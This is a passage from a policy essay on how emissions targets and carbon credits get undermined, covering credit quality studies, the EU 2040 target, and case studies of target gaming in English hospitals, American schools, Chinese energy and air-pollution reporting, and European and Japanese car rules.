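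Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), another very potent gas. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that one plant's rate of SF₆ waste rose from 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent after it began claiming credits. Russia had removed safeguards at three of the plants and never applied them at the fourth. The harm came from European companies that bought the credits and emitted more carbon dioxide themselves. The extra gas did no direct harm because the plants burned it.

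In a companion study, the researchers estimated that Joint Implementation had raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes, and that it may have undermined the EU carbon market's target by 400 million. They had serious doubts about more than 80 per cent of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, which issued nine-tenths of the total. They rated 97 per cent of Germany's credits and 70 per cent of Poland's as high quality. Poland's Kyoto target was also loose, so a loose target doesn't fully explain the poor quality of Russia's credits, and weak oversight also contributed.

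### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. These projects had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. They included only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar forests outside a project or a factory's own record before it could earn credits. For each project, they divided the emissions cut it had probably achieved by the number of credits it had issued.

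| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Factories produced extra gas |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines assumed too much clearing |
| SF₆ destruction | 16% | Factories produced extra gas |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated the savings in fuel |
| Wind power in China | 0% | Companies would probably have built the turbines anyway |
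| Forest management in the United States | 0% | Owners enrolled forests they already logged lightly |

Overall, less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real emission cuts. In an Indian trial, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 households chosen at random from 187. Two-fifths of the 96 kept using their old stove as well, and the group burned about as much wood as the households without new stoves.

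The programme for American forest projects often set the baseline at the average amount of carbon per hectare for similar forests in the region. Owners who had logged less than average for decades could join and collect credits for the difference without changing anything, and no one had to make a dishonest forecast. The same problem arises when developers seek out sites with overestimated savings, except that these owners already had the sites.

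The 16 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. The two zeros mean that studies detected no effect, and the zero for wind comes from a single study. The sample covers only the projects that researchers happened to examine, which included no landfills or coal mines. But the estimate also leaves out permanence and double counting, and accounting for them would lower it.

### New evidence on forests

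Some developers rejected the findings on forests, arguing that outside researchers disagreed with one another and relied on global maps that miss deforestation. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested these objections in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* by combining six independent evaluations of 44 projects, almost half of the projects producing such credits by 2020.

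In 36 of the 44 projects, less forest disappeared than in comparable unprotected areas, but the difference was statistically significant in only 12. The projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 26.5. The maps don't explain this gap, since the independent map that the researchers tested showed more deforestation inside the project areas than the developers' maps did, a median of 0.26 per cent a year compared with 0.17.

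A better explanation is the developers' choice of comparison areas. One project in Peru based its forecast on land just outside its border. People could reach that land in 14 hours on average, compared with 26 hours for the project itself. Loggers and farmers clear accessible forest first, so the comparison exaggerated the threat to the project's forest. The same bias appeared across the 17 projects that published maps of their comparison areas. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, concluded that unmeasured differences between the forests could not account for the excess credits.

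Julia Jones, who worked on both studies, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". That is a fair defence of the guards and villages that many projects support, but it doesn't help a buyer who has used credits to justify emitting eleven tonnes when only one tonne was saved.

### What this would do to the European target

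The final EU law requires a cut of at least 85 per cent at home and allows up to 5 points of credits. If a share q of the credits is real, the cut that the atmosphere experiences is

effective cut = 85 + 5q

| Share of credits that are real | Effective cut | Emissions left, as a share of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 90% | 10% |
| q = 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| q = 0.16, from Probst and colleagues | 85.8% | 14.2% |
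| q = 0.09, from Swinfield and colleagues | 85.5% | 14.5% |

At q = 0.16, the EU would report a 90 per cent cut in 2040, but about 200 million tonnes of that year's cut would not be real. To make up the full 5 points with credits of this quality, it would have to buy about 31 points' worth, or roughly 1.5 billion credits in a single year. That is more than a quarter of all the credits the main programmes had issued by the time of the 2024 review.

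Old credits may be a poor guide to the quality of those the EU will buy after 2036. Average quality depends heavily on the mix of projects, which a government can choose. If every credit were as good as those for HFC-23, the effective cut would be 88.4 per cent. Verra and another large programme, the Gold Standard, have already excluded wind farms in most countries, and one newer method for nitric acid plants probably awards fewer credits than the plants' emission cuts justify. But at least one newer programme still accepts wind farms, and developers still have just as much reason to look for generous baselines. Brookings' *Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (2026) describes the uncertainty from assumed baselines as unavoidable, even among projects that use the same method.

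### Cheaper cuts and stricter rules

Economists originally supported credits because the same money can buy a larger cut abroad. Building an efficient power station in a fast-growing country is usually cheaper than closing a working one early in a rich country. The size of the advantage depends on q, the share of each credit that is real. If a credit costs €40, a real tonne costs €40/q. If the next tonne cut in Europe costs €200, credits are cheaper only when q is above 0.2. At 0.16, a real tonne from abroad costs €250. The buyer doesn't notice, because it pays only €40 for each tonne in its accounts.

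Credits also send money to countries that need it. *The EU has given itself six years* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, mentions this as a purpose of the EU's return to a market it left in 2020. Malte Toetzke, who co-wrote the 2024 review, argues in a press release from the Technical University of Munich (2024) that programmes should admit only projects that are hard to finance any other way. Credits would then cost more, giving companies a stronger reason to cut their own emissions.

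The CDM drew in developing countries on a large scale, but most of the money went to a few of the better-off ones. Rich countries could instead pay for cuts abroad without counting them towards their own targets. Wara suggested a fund like the one under the Montreal Protocol, which covers the cost of a cut rather than paying the market value of a credit. Under a newer proposal, which Das describes in *EU can fund climate results abroad for more credible carbon credits*, the EU would use special funds to reward developing countries for measured emissions cuts, but it would still count the results towards its 5 points.

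Supporters of the 2040 deal have more confidence in new rules. Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement creates a successor to the CDM, supervised by the United Nations. Developers must set baselines below the emissions they would expect without the project, and lower them over time. The registry cancels 2 per cent of new credits, and a further 5 per cent help pay for adaptation to climate change. When a country allows a buyer abroad to count a credit towards the buyer's target, it must add the tonne back to its own emissions total, so that only one country claims it.

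These rules are better than the CDM's, but they still depend on forecasts. In the forest example, a developer who had to set the baseline 10 per cent below its own forecast would still claim 90,000 tonnes instead of the true 60,000. Adding tonnes back also works best when the seller has a demanding target, as the Russian credits showed. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against the use of such credits, argues in *CMW feedback to call for evidence on international credits in 2040 target* (2026) that the rules are too weak to guarantee quality.

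The EU can add stricter conditions of its own. According to Öko-Institut's *International credits and post-2030 national climate targets*, the Commission should propose the detailed rules by early 2027. The rules could exclude the worst types of project, or allow developers to sell credits only after independent researchers have compared the results with those in similar places, as Swinfield and colleagues recommend. Either condition would probably raise q, but it would also make credits scarcer and more expensive, which would disappoint the governments that wanted a cheap alternative to domestic cuts.

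### Company targets

Companies use credits with far less supervision. More than half of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies have promised to reach net zero, and many now say this means cutting emissions by at least 90 per cent. NewClimate Institute, a German research group, found a significant mismatch between these promises and what companies were doing. The companies' targets for 2030 often involved no real change in what they made or how they made it. Some relied on what the institute calls "false accounting solutions", including carbon credits and certificates for renewable electricity.

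The credits were often of poor quality. *Carbon credit markets*, a review of recent research from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, cites a study of the 20 largest corporate buyers from 2020 to 2023. Most of these companies consistently bought cheap, low-quality credits, largely from projects that had started issuing credits a decade or more earlier, so their money paid for little that was new.

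Companies also have trouble measuring the emissions of their suppliers and customers, known as Scope 3 emissions. Many multiply the amount they spend on a material by an average emissions rate. If a carmaker spends €1 million on steel and the average is 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro, it reports 2,000 tonnes. It can lower this figure only by spending less. If it pays €1.2 million for the same amount of cleaner steel, the figure rises to 2,400 tonnes.

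NewClimate Institute would supplement emissions targets with measures of specific changes, such as the electric share of a carmaker's sales. These are harder to meet with credits, but they are also proxies. A carmaker could raise its electric share while selling more petrol cars, which is a good reason to keep the emissions target.

Frédéric Ducoulombier, a researcher at the French business school EDHEC, thinks critics blame the targets for problems that companies cannot solve alone, such as the lack of affordable clean technology. He notes in *When net zero targets fail, fix the system, not the frameworks* (2026) that 239 companies missed a deadline for submitting net-zero targets, but more than 10,000 have had climate targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, the main standard-setter. The initiative checks that a target fits a path to 1.5°C but doesn't judge whether the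 company can follow that path. The consultancy Accenture found just 13 per cent of the 2,000 largest companies on track for net zero by 2050.

Ambitious companies may be more likely to set targets, so a difference between companies with and without targets doesn't show that the targets changed what companies do. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, a paper from the Grantham Research Institute in London, compared companies before and after they adopted a net-zero target with companies that had not adopted one. They found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts. Their estimates are consistent with gradual reductions but too imprecise to confirm them. Companies with targets did improve at some of the more demanding tasks, such as planning for different climate scenarios or disclosing the carbon price they use in their decisions.

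Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the targets are more than symbolic but don't transform companies immediately. The average effect is weak partly because companies without targets also began publishing their emissions and giving boards responsibility for climate policy, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The comparison therefore can't rule out that the spread of targets encouraged other companies to change too. But companies that adopt targets often seem to be announcing changes they had already begun.

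## Attaching rewards, penalties and deadlines

A company that misses its own net-zero target usually pays no fine, which may partly explain why such targets have had weak effects. Governments can impose stronger penalties, such as fining a carmaker, restructuring a school or blocking an official's promotion, and they can set a deadline for meeting the target. This pressure often produces real improvement, but people have limited time and money, and they may divert both from work the target doesn't measure.

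### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. One of its examples is an American dispute over whether to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

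Suppose a teacher spends b hours a week on basic skills and h hours on reasoning, and only basic skills affect the test score. The school pays

wage = fixed sum + bonus rate × score

The teacher is happy to work 40 hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how the hours are split between basic skills and reasoning. The value of the teaching is b × h, the hours on basic skills times the hours on reasoning, so pupils need some of each. On a fixed wage, the head can ask for an even split, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400. If the school adds even a small bonus that rewards only basic skills, the teacher moves every hour to them. Even if the bonus also persuades the teacher to work 45 hours, the value falls to 45 × 0 = 0.

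Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in a case like this has no bonus, even when the measured task is valuable and the worker doesn't mind risk. In their own example, a homeowner could reward a builder for finishing on time but not for courtesy or attention to detail.

The result is so stark because an hour on one task costs the teacher exactly as much as an hour on the other, and teaching without any reasoning is worthless. In a milder version, the teacher does some work on reasoning for its own sake, and an extra hour of basic skills displaces only part of an hour of it. If the test measures basic skills exactly, the best bonus per hour is

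bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value of another hour of basic skills, B₂ is the value of another hour of reasoning, and d is the number of hours of reasoning displaced by each extra hour of basic skills. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 16 and d is 0.5, the bonus should be 2, even though the basic skills are worth 10. If d is 0.75, the bonus should be −2, so the school would do better to discourage test preparation. But if the two tasks help each other, d is negative and the bonus should be more than 10. If teachers dislike risk, luck in the scores is another reason to keep the bonus small.

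An employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong incentive for the first doesn't distract the second. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and it doesn't prevent outright cheating. In 1989, for example, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils test answers.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

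In 2000 the British government announced a four-hour limit on the time patients in England could spend in a hospital's accident and emergency department (A&E). Hospitals had until December 2004 to start admitting, transferring or discharging every patient within that time. The government offered investment money to hospitals that met the target early and published star ratings for all hospitals. Managers of poorly performing hospitals could lose their jobs.

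Emergency staff objected that moving some patients to meet the deadline would be bad medicine, for instance during resuscitation. In a parliamentary answer, a minister announced that the government had agreed a list of clinical exceptions with doctors' and nurses' organisations (Hansard, 2003). The standard that came into force a year later required 98 per cent compliance, which left room for such cases.

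The National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) found that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. More people were using the service, so a fall in demand can't explain the improvement.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the official figure for 2004–05, 96 per cent within four hours, with a survey in which 77 per cent of patients reported waits that short. The survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier. Although patients may misjudge how long they waited, the comparison suggests that hospitals exaggerated a real improvement.

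Bevan and Hood also list ways hospitals improved their figures. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target limited how long patients could wait on a trolley for a bed, and some hospitals met it by putting the trolleys in a hallway and calling them beds. According to BBC News' *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?*, hospitals also moved patients to assessment wards next to A&E, which stopped the four-hour clock.

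The effect of penalties is easier to see in the ambulance service, because its target existed before they did. Since 1996 crews had been expected to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40 per cent. After the government made the target a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent by the end of the year. The pressure made ambulances faster, but it also led to false records. Inspectors later found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

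The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report came from a target for new eye patients. A major hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The case closely matches the teacher's choice between two tasks, because the same doctors saw both new and follow-up patients.

### What shorter waits did for patients

The number of patients leaving A&E spikes just before the four-hour mark, which looks like more evidence of gaming. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) used that spike to test whether the rush harmed patients. They estimated what waiting times would have been without the target by fitting a smooth curve to the data away from the four-hour mark. They then compared actual treatment and deaths with the levels expected if the same patients had waited longer.

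The target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it brought within the target time. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3 per cent, which is still a large effect for a change in waiting time.

Doctors also admitted more people to hospital to end their waits within the time limit. These extra patients received little treatment on the wards, but admitting them raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. To check whether the admissions had saved lives, Gruber and colleagues compared days when the wards were more and less crowded. The target's effect on admissions varied with crowding, but its effect on deaths didn't. The effects on deaths and waiting times both varied with the severity of patients' conditions, so the shorter waits, rather than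 the admissions, probably saved the lives.

The method assumes that doctors didn't choose healthier patients to hurry through. The researchers found few meaningful differences in the characteristics they could observe, but they couldn't observe everything a doctor sees. Their estimate excludes any benefit from the computers and staff that hospitals added because of the target. Even so, this is good evidence that a distorted response to a target can help the people it is meant to serve.

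England's other waiting-time targets also appear to have reduced long waits. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had waited more than a year for a planned operation, according to official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't impose the same penalties, the shares who had waited that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

### The target after 2010

The government lowered the A&E standard to 95 per cent in 2010, but penalties remained substantial. Gruber and colleagues report that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the standard in a given week had to pay about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating one.

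Hospitals last met the standard nationally in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) puts performance at 74.9 per cent in 2025–26, up from a low of 70.8 per cent three years earlier. The 95 per cent standard still exists, but the health service has openly weakened its target, now aiming for 85 per cent by 2028–29 while keeping the definition the same.

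A single national figure hides large differences between departments. Minor-injury units and specialist departments meet the limit about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the major departments that treat the most serious cases. With a national figure of about 75 per cent, these rates imply that major departments handle about 60 per cent of visits. If that share fell to 50 per cent and no department became faster, the national figure would rise to about 78 per cent. NHS Providers, which represents hospitals and other health services, reports that experimental data now include a separate figure for the major and specialist departments. In April 2026 it was 64.4 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent overall.

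The limit also gives a hospital little reason to hurry once a patient has passed it, because a five-hour wait counts the same as a twenty-hour one. The share of patients waiting at least 12 hours has risen from about 3 per cent before the pandemic to about 10 per cent. The National Audit Office links long waits mainly to full wards and delays in sending recovered patients home, and a penalty on the emergency department can do little about either.

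### American schools and the meaning of "proficient"

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in the United States in 2002, set the more ambitious target of making every pupil proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. Schools had to make enough progress each year, overall and for groups such as poor or disabled pupils. A school that kept failing had to let its pupils transfer elsewhere and eventually faced restructuring.

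Many politicians who wanted higher standards didn't want the federal government to write the tests. The law therefore let each state write its own, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011). Each state also chose the score that counted as proficient. The law's main promise applied to the whole country, but a state could get closer to it by making its test easier.

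Suppose the scores in one state follow a bell curve with an average of 240, and about two-thirds of pupils score between 210 and 270. If the pass mark is 240, half the pupils count as proficient. If officials lower it to 225, 69 per cent do, even though no pupil's score has changed. The state's published results alone wouldn't show whether pupils had improved or the test had become easier to pass.

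Federal researchers could compare the pass marks because pupils in every state also took a common test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards onto the NAEP Scales* (Schneider, 2007) describes the method. If 70 per cent of a state's pupils passed the state test, the researchers took the NAEP score that 70 per cent of pupils in that state reached as the state's pass mark on the common scale. The marks differed by 60 to 80 points on a 500-point scale, according to MERLOT's *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency*, a summary of the federal study. A pupil who was proficient in one state could therefore be well below the pass mark in another.

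Many of these differences reflected old choices by the states rather than a response to the law, so changes over time are better evidence of its effect. Viadero (2009), in *NCES Finds States Lowered ‘Proficiency’ Bar*, reports that nearly half of the changes states made to their tests between 2005 and 2007 made them less rigorous. An early version of the article wrongly said that most states had lowered their standards. The evidence shows that some did, but not that there was a general race to the bottom.

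The law also gave teachers a reason to focus on pupils close to the pass mark, since only they could change the result quickly. In Chicago, the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found gains for children in the middle of the range but little or none for the weakest. This would have happened even if Illinois had not changed its standard.

Pupils did learn more mathematics. Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states that held schools to account before the law with states that didn't. The law brought more change to the second group, so any additional improvement there was probably due to it. By 2007 it had raised the mathematics scores of fourth-graders (about nine or ten years old) by 0.22 standard deviations. In the imaginary state, that would raise the share of pupils above an unchanged pass mark from 50 to about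 59 per cent. Nationally, weaker pupils gained as well as the strongest. Dee and Jacob found no improvement in reading.

Lowering the pass mark in the example therefore raises the published figure twice as much as the law did through better teaching, and costs almost nothing. No state reached 100 per cent. The federal government began exempting states from the deadline in 2012, and Congress replaced the law in 2015. EdSurge's *How Can a Student Be ‘Proficient’ in One State But Not Another?* (2018) reports that the gap between state standards was narrowing by 2018.

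### Power cuts in China

China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 aimed to cut energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, by 20 per cent. The central government gave each province its own target. Most had to cut by about 20 per cent, but provinces that were poorer or used less energy, such as Tibet and Hainan, had targets as low as 12 per cent. An official who missed the target could lose a promotion.

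A target for energy intensity was easier to reconcile with economic growth than a limit on total energy use, because a province could keep building factories as long as output grew faster than energy use. The final cut in intensity was officially 19.1 per cent, close to the target. Output grew by about 70 per cent over the same period, so total energy use still rose by more than a third.

Much of the improvement was real. The government closed more than 70 gigawatts of small, inefficient coal-fired power stations, and the average station's coal use per kilowatt-hour fell by about a tenth. Many factories also installed more efficient equipment.

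By the end of 2009 intensity had fallen by about 15.6 per cent, which left a further 5 per cent to cut in 2010. It hardly changed in the first half of that year, because the government's response to the financial crisis had revived heavy industry. To meet the target in full, officials would have had to cut intensity by about 10 per cent in the second half, more than twice the usual annual pace.

Some local governments cut off electricity. Steel and cement works stopped production, and in Anping, a county in Hebei province, the cuts also reached homes, a hospital and traffic lights. Cutting power to homes is an especially effective way to improve the ratio of energy use to output, because households use energy but add little to recorded output. Factories with orders to fill ran diesel generators, which were less efficient and dirtier than the grid and added to a diesel shortage that autumn.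 The central government told local officials to stop cutting off households, but it had also given them a deadline and a strong reason to meet it.

### Carbon dioxide limits for European cars

In 1998 European carmakers agreed voluntarily to reduce the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, but they missed the target. In 2009 the European Union replaced the agreement with a law that required an average of 130 grams by 2015 and 95 by 2020, a date it later moved to 2021. A carmaker that exceeds its limit now pays €95 for each excess gram, for every car it sells, so a company that sells a million cars and misses by 10 grams owes €950 million.

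Germany's large, powerful cars emitted more than the small ones that French and Italian companies specialised in, so a uniform limit would have hit German makers hardest. Governments settled on a limit that rose with weight:

limit = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

M is the average weight of a carmaker's cars in kilograms. A carmaker whose cars averaged 1,572 kilograms could emit 139 grams, while one whose cars averaged 1,172 kilograms could emit only 121.

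This concession removed much of the reward for making cars lighter. Suppose a carmaker takes 100 kilograms out of a model and its emissions fall by 6 grams. The limit falls by 4.6 grams, so the company gets only 1.4 grams closer to compliance. The EU periodically adjusts the reference weight of 1,372 kilograms to reflect the cars people buy, which stops a general increase in weight from loosening the overall limit for long. But each carmaker still gains if its cars are heavier than its rivals' cars.

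### Diesel and the test

Diesel engines helped carmakers reduce carbon dioxide emissions because they emit less per kilometre than similar petrol engines. Diesel's share of new cars in western Europe rose from less than a quarter in the mid-1990s to about 55 per cent in 2011. The binding limits can explain only part of this rise, because much of it came before them and low taxes on diesel fuel also encouraged it.

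Diesel cars emit more nitrogen oxides than petrol cars. These gases damage people's lungs and help form fine particles in the air, but the carbon target didn't cover them. Separate rules limited them less strictly for diesel than for petrol, and many diesel cars exceeded even those limits on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to reduce this pollution only during tests. Jan Eiof Jonson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the excess nitrogen oxides from diesel cars were causing about 5,000 early deaths a year in Europe. Those deaths result from both the carbon target and the failure of pollution rules.

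Carmakers also learned to do well on the carbon dioxide test. They could fit special tyres, test at the most favourable temperature and tune the engine to a gentle driving pattern that few owners followed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and about 42 per cent more in 2015.

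| Average for new cars, grams per kilometre | 2001 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | 170 | 120 | −29% |
| Estimated on the road | 185 | 170 | −8% |

Nearly three-quarters of the official reduction therefore failed to appear on the road. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, but it gave plug-in hybrids another large advantage. These cars have a battery and a combustion engine, so their official emissions depend on how often the owner is assumed to charge them:

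official emissions = (1 − assumed electric share) × emissions with the engine running

If a car emits 150 grams when running on its engine and the assumed electric share is 80 per cent, its official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives electrically only 30 per cent of the time, the true figure is 105 grams, three and a half times as much. In 2024 the European Commission found almost exactly that ratio in data recorded by cars first registered in 2021. The EU had already decided in 2023 to lower the assumed share in two steps, starting in 2025.

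### What the limits achieved and the 2035 rule

The limits had a much larger effect once the 95-gram standard began to apply. Battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars rose from about 3 per cent of sales in 2019 to 11 per cent in 2020 and 18 per cent in 2021. National subsidies helped, but carmakers had also timed new models to avoid fines. Fully electric cars have no exhaust, so their zero rating is accurate for the car itself, although it leaves out emissions from making the battery and generating the electricity. In 2023 and 2024, when the limit stayed nearly the same, average emissions barely changed.

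In 2023 the EU agreed to require a 100 per cent cut in exhaust emissions from new cars by 2035. Germany held up the final vote until the Commission promised a way to allow cars that run only on fuels made with captured carbon. Two years later, carmakers won permission to average their emissions over 2025 to 2027, so a company that missed its limit in 2025 could make up for it later instead of paying a fine at once.

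In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change. It would lower the emissions cut required by 2035 from 100 per cent to 90, and makers would have to compensate for the remaining 10 per cent by using low-carbon steel made in the EU or supplying cleaner fuels. New cars could then emit an average of about 11 grams per kilometre, roughly the average if one car in eleven emitted 120 grams and the rest emitted none. The compensation resembles the foreign credits in the EU's 2040 target, since savings elsewhere would offset the remaining emissions. Cleaner steelmaking helps the climate, but the steel industry already has its own carbon market and might have made the same change anyway.

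### Heavier cars in Japan

Koichiro Ito and James Sallee's *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) gives unusually clear evidence of how carmakers respond to weight-based rules. Japan sets fuel-economy standards by weight class. A car just above the boundary between two classes faces a noticeably easier standard than one just below it, so adding a few kilograms can save a company a costly engine improvement.

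Ito and Sallee found large clusters of cars just above the weight boundaries. Without the rule, weights should be spread fairly smoothly across each boundary. When Japan changed its weight classes, the clusters moved to the new boundaries, so they are hard to attribute to buyers' tastes. Ito and Sallee estimated that about a tenth of cars on the market had gained weight in response to the rule, by an average of about 110 kilograms.

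Extra weight increases fuel use and makes a car more dangerous to people in other vehicles, so Japan had created an incentive that worked against its own aim. Europe's sloping formula also allows a slightly easier limit for every extra kilogram, but it has no boundaries for cars to cluster around, so researchers can't detect the same response as easily.

Weight-based rules can lower the total cost of compliance because they are less strict for companies whose cars are expensive to improve. But Ito and Sallee show that letting companies trade compliance credits lowers costs more effectively and gives them no reason to make cars heavier. A government could still protect makers of heavy cars by giving them more credits at the start, much as American politicians did for coal-burning power stations.

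### Which harms came from the concessions

Imagining the penalties without the concessions helps separate the harms each caused. If England had exempted no patients, hospitals would still have kept ambulances waiting, and doctors might have moved people in the middle of resuscitation, so the exemption improved the target. If the European emissions limit had ignored cars' weight, carmakers would still have exploited the test and sold diesels, possibly more of them, because German companies would have needed larger emissions cuts.

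| Target | Main term that eased agreement | Harm from pressure on the measure | Harm that depended on the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| English A&E waits | Exceptions for some patients | Queuing ambulances, needless admissions | Little evidence of any |
| American test results | States define proficiency | Less attention to the weakest pupils | Lower pass marks |
| Chinese energy intensity | No limit on total energy use | Power cuts, diesel generators | Little restraint on total growth |
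| European car emissions | Higher limits for heavier cars | Dirty air, exaggerated test results | Less reason to make cars lighter |

Both the concession and the penalties contributed to the lower pass marks in American schools. States had always been free to define proficiency, but after 2002 a strict definition could bring penalties on their schools. A common national standard would have prevented states from lowering the pass mark, and without the penalties they would have had much less reason to do so. The demand for 100 per cent proficiency gave them even more reason, because no state could expect to meet it honestly.

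Whether a concession leads to gaming depends heavily on who controls the thing it refers to. American states faced embarrassment over their failing schools and could change the pass mark. Japanese carmakers could make their cars heavier. English hospitals couldn't rewrite the list of exceptions, and the 98 per cent standard limited how often they could use it.

In China, the deadline itself caused the main harm. European carmakers also faced a fixed date for the 95-gram limit, but they had years to prepare and could meet much of it by selling electric cars. By the summer of 2010, Chinese officials had only a few months left to meet their target. That was too little time to modernise a steelworks, which takes years, but a county could cut off its electricity within hours.

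## Checking and revising the target

When officials in Anping cut off a hospital's electricity to meet an energy target, everyone in the county could see it. Other ways of improving a number are harder to notice, such as an official lowering a pollution reading at a desk or a statistics office changing a definition in a footnote. Outsiders can still find many of these changes, but deciding what to do about them is harder, because any revision of the target gives another chance to the people who wanted a weaker one.

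### Readings just under the limit

In the 2000s the Chinese government judged city officials partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when an index of air pollution stayed below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city could earn up to 20 points towards its environmental grade:

points = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

Here p is the share of blue-sky days in the year, and a city got the full 20 points at 85 per cent. Each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. This gave cities a strong incentive to turn days that narrowly missed the limit into blue-sky days, but no points for making a very polluted day slightly cleaner.

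For *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) obtained the confidential daily readings behind the index for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. If nobody interferes, days slightly over the limit should be about as common as days slightly under it, because the weather doesn't depend on the limit. A city that reports 30 days just under and only 8 just over therefore gives reason to suspect interference.

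They found a sharp break of this kind in about half the cities for PM10 (dust particles up to 10 micrometres across), but none for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. Dust was the usual reason for missing a blue-sky day, so officials had little to gain from altering the other readings. Suspicious reports were more common on days with little wind and good visibility, when residents were less likely to doubt them.

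A cluster of results just inside a limit doesn't prove that anybody lied. In English hospitals, departures spiked just before four hours partly because doctors really did treat patients faster, and doctors can choose the minute a patient leaves. Nobody can control a city's air that precisely. Ghanem and Zhang argue that closing factories late in the year would produce more days under the limit but not a sudden break at it, though they call their evidence only suggestive. A test for such a break also can't detect an official who lowers every reading by the same percentage, because that creates no break.

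### A measure that earns nobody a reward

Comparing the reported number with another measurement of the same thing can catch an official who distorts it, provided nobody has a reason to distort the second measurement. Patient surveys provided this check on hospital waits, and road tests of cars provided it for carbon dioxide limits.

China's air pollution data offered an unusually good opportunity to test for misreporting. From about 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time. Before that, local officials collected and reported the data without any outside check. The equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so if the figures jumped on the day a city joined the system, the likely cause was a change in reporting.

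Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, examined 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose immediately by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. The average after the change was 99.5, so the earlier reports had left out roughly a third of the dust. Satellite measurements of haze didn't jump. The measurements cover the whole depth of the atmosphere, so they are a rough guide to the air at street level, but they were good enough to rule out a sudden change in the weather or in the pollution itself.

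The researchers could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. They found clear underreporting in 33 of them, and in 12 the gap was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and dirtier cities tended to underreport more. The old rules had made underreporting easy because a city could calculate its annual average from as few as 60 days of readings, while the new rules required at least 324.

The false readings probably affected people's health as well as officials' careers. Greenstone and colleagues found that after automation, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20 per cent. Publicity around the new system may explain some of the increase, but people who believed the old figures had less reason to protect themselves.

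Automation also shifted cheating to the monitoring equipment. In late 2016, police in Xi'an arrested five local environmental officials for stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors, among other sabotage (Caixin Global, 2017). Satellite measurements would help to catch this too, because the yarn filters only the air that reaches the detector.

### Recomputing China's carbon intensity

When the definition has changed, a second measurement isn't enough. Someone has to recalculate the old results under the new rules or the new results under the old ones. China's latest climate figures need to be recalculated in this way.

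In its plan for 2021 to 2025, the Chinese government promised to cut carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 18 per cent. By mid-2025 the country was "bound to miss" the target, according to Carbon Brief's *Record solar growth keeps China’s CO2 falling in first half of 2025*. The official yearly figures, including the 5 per cent fall CGTN (2026) reported for 2025, add up to a fall of 12.4 per cent. Yet in early 2026 the government put the total fall at 17.7 per cent.

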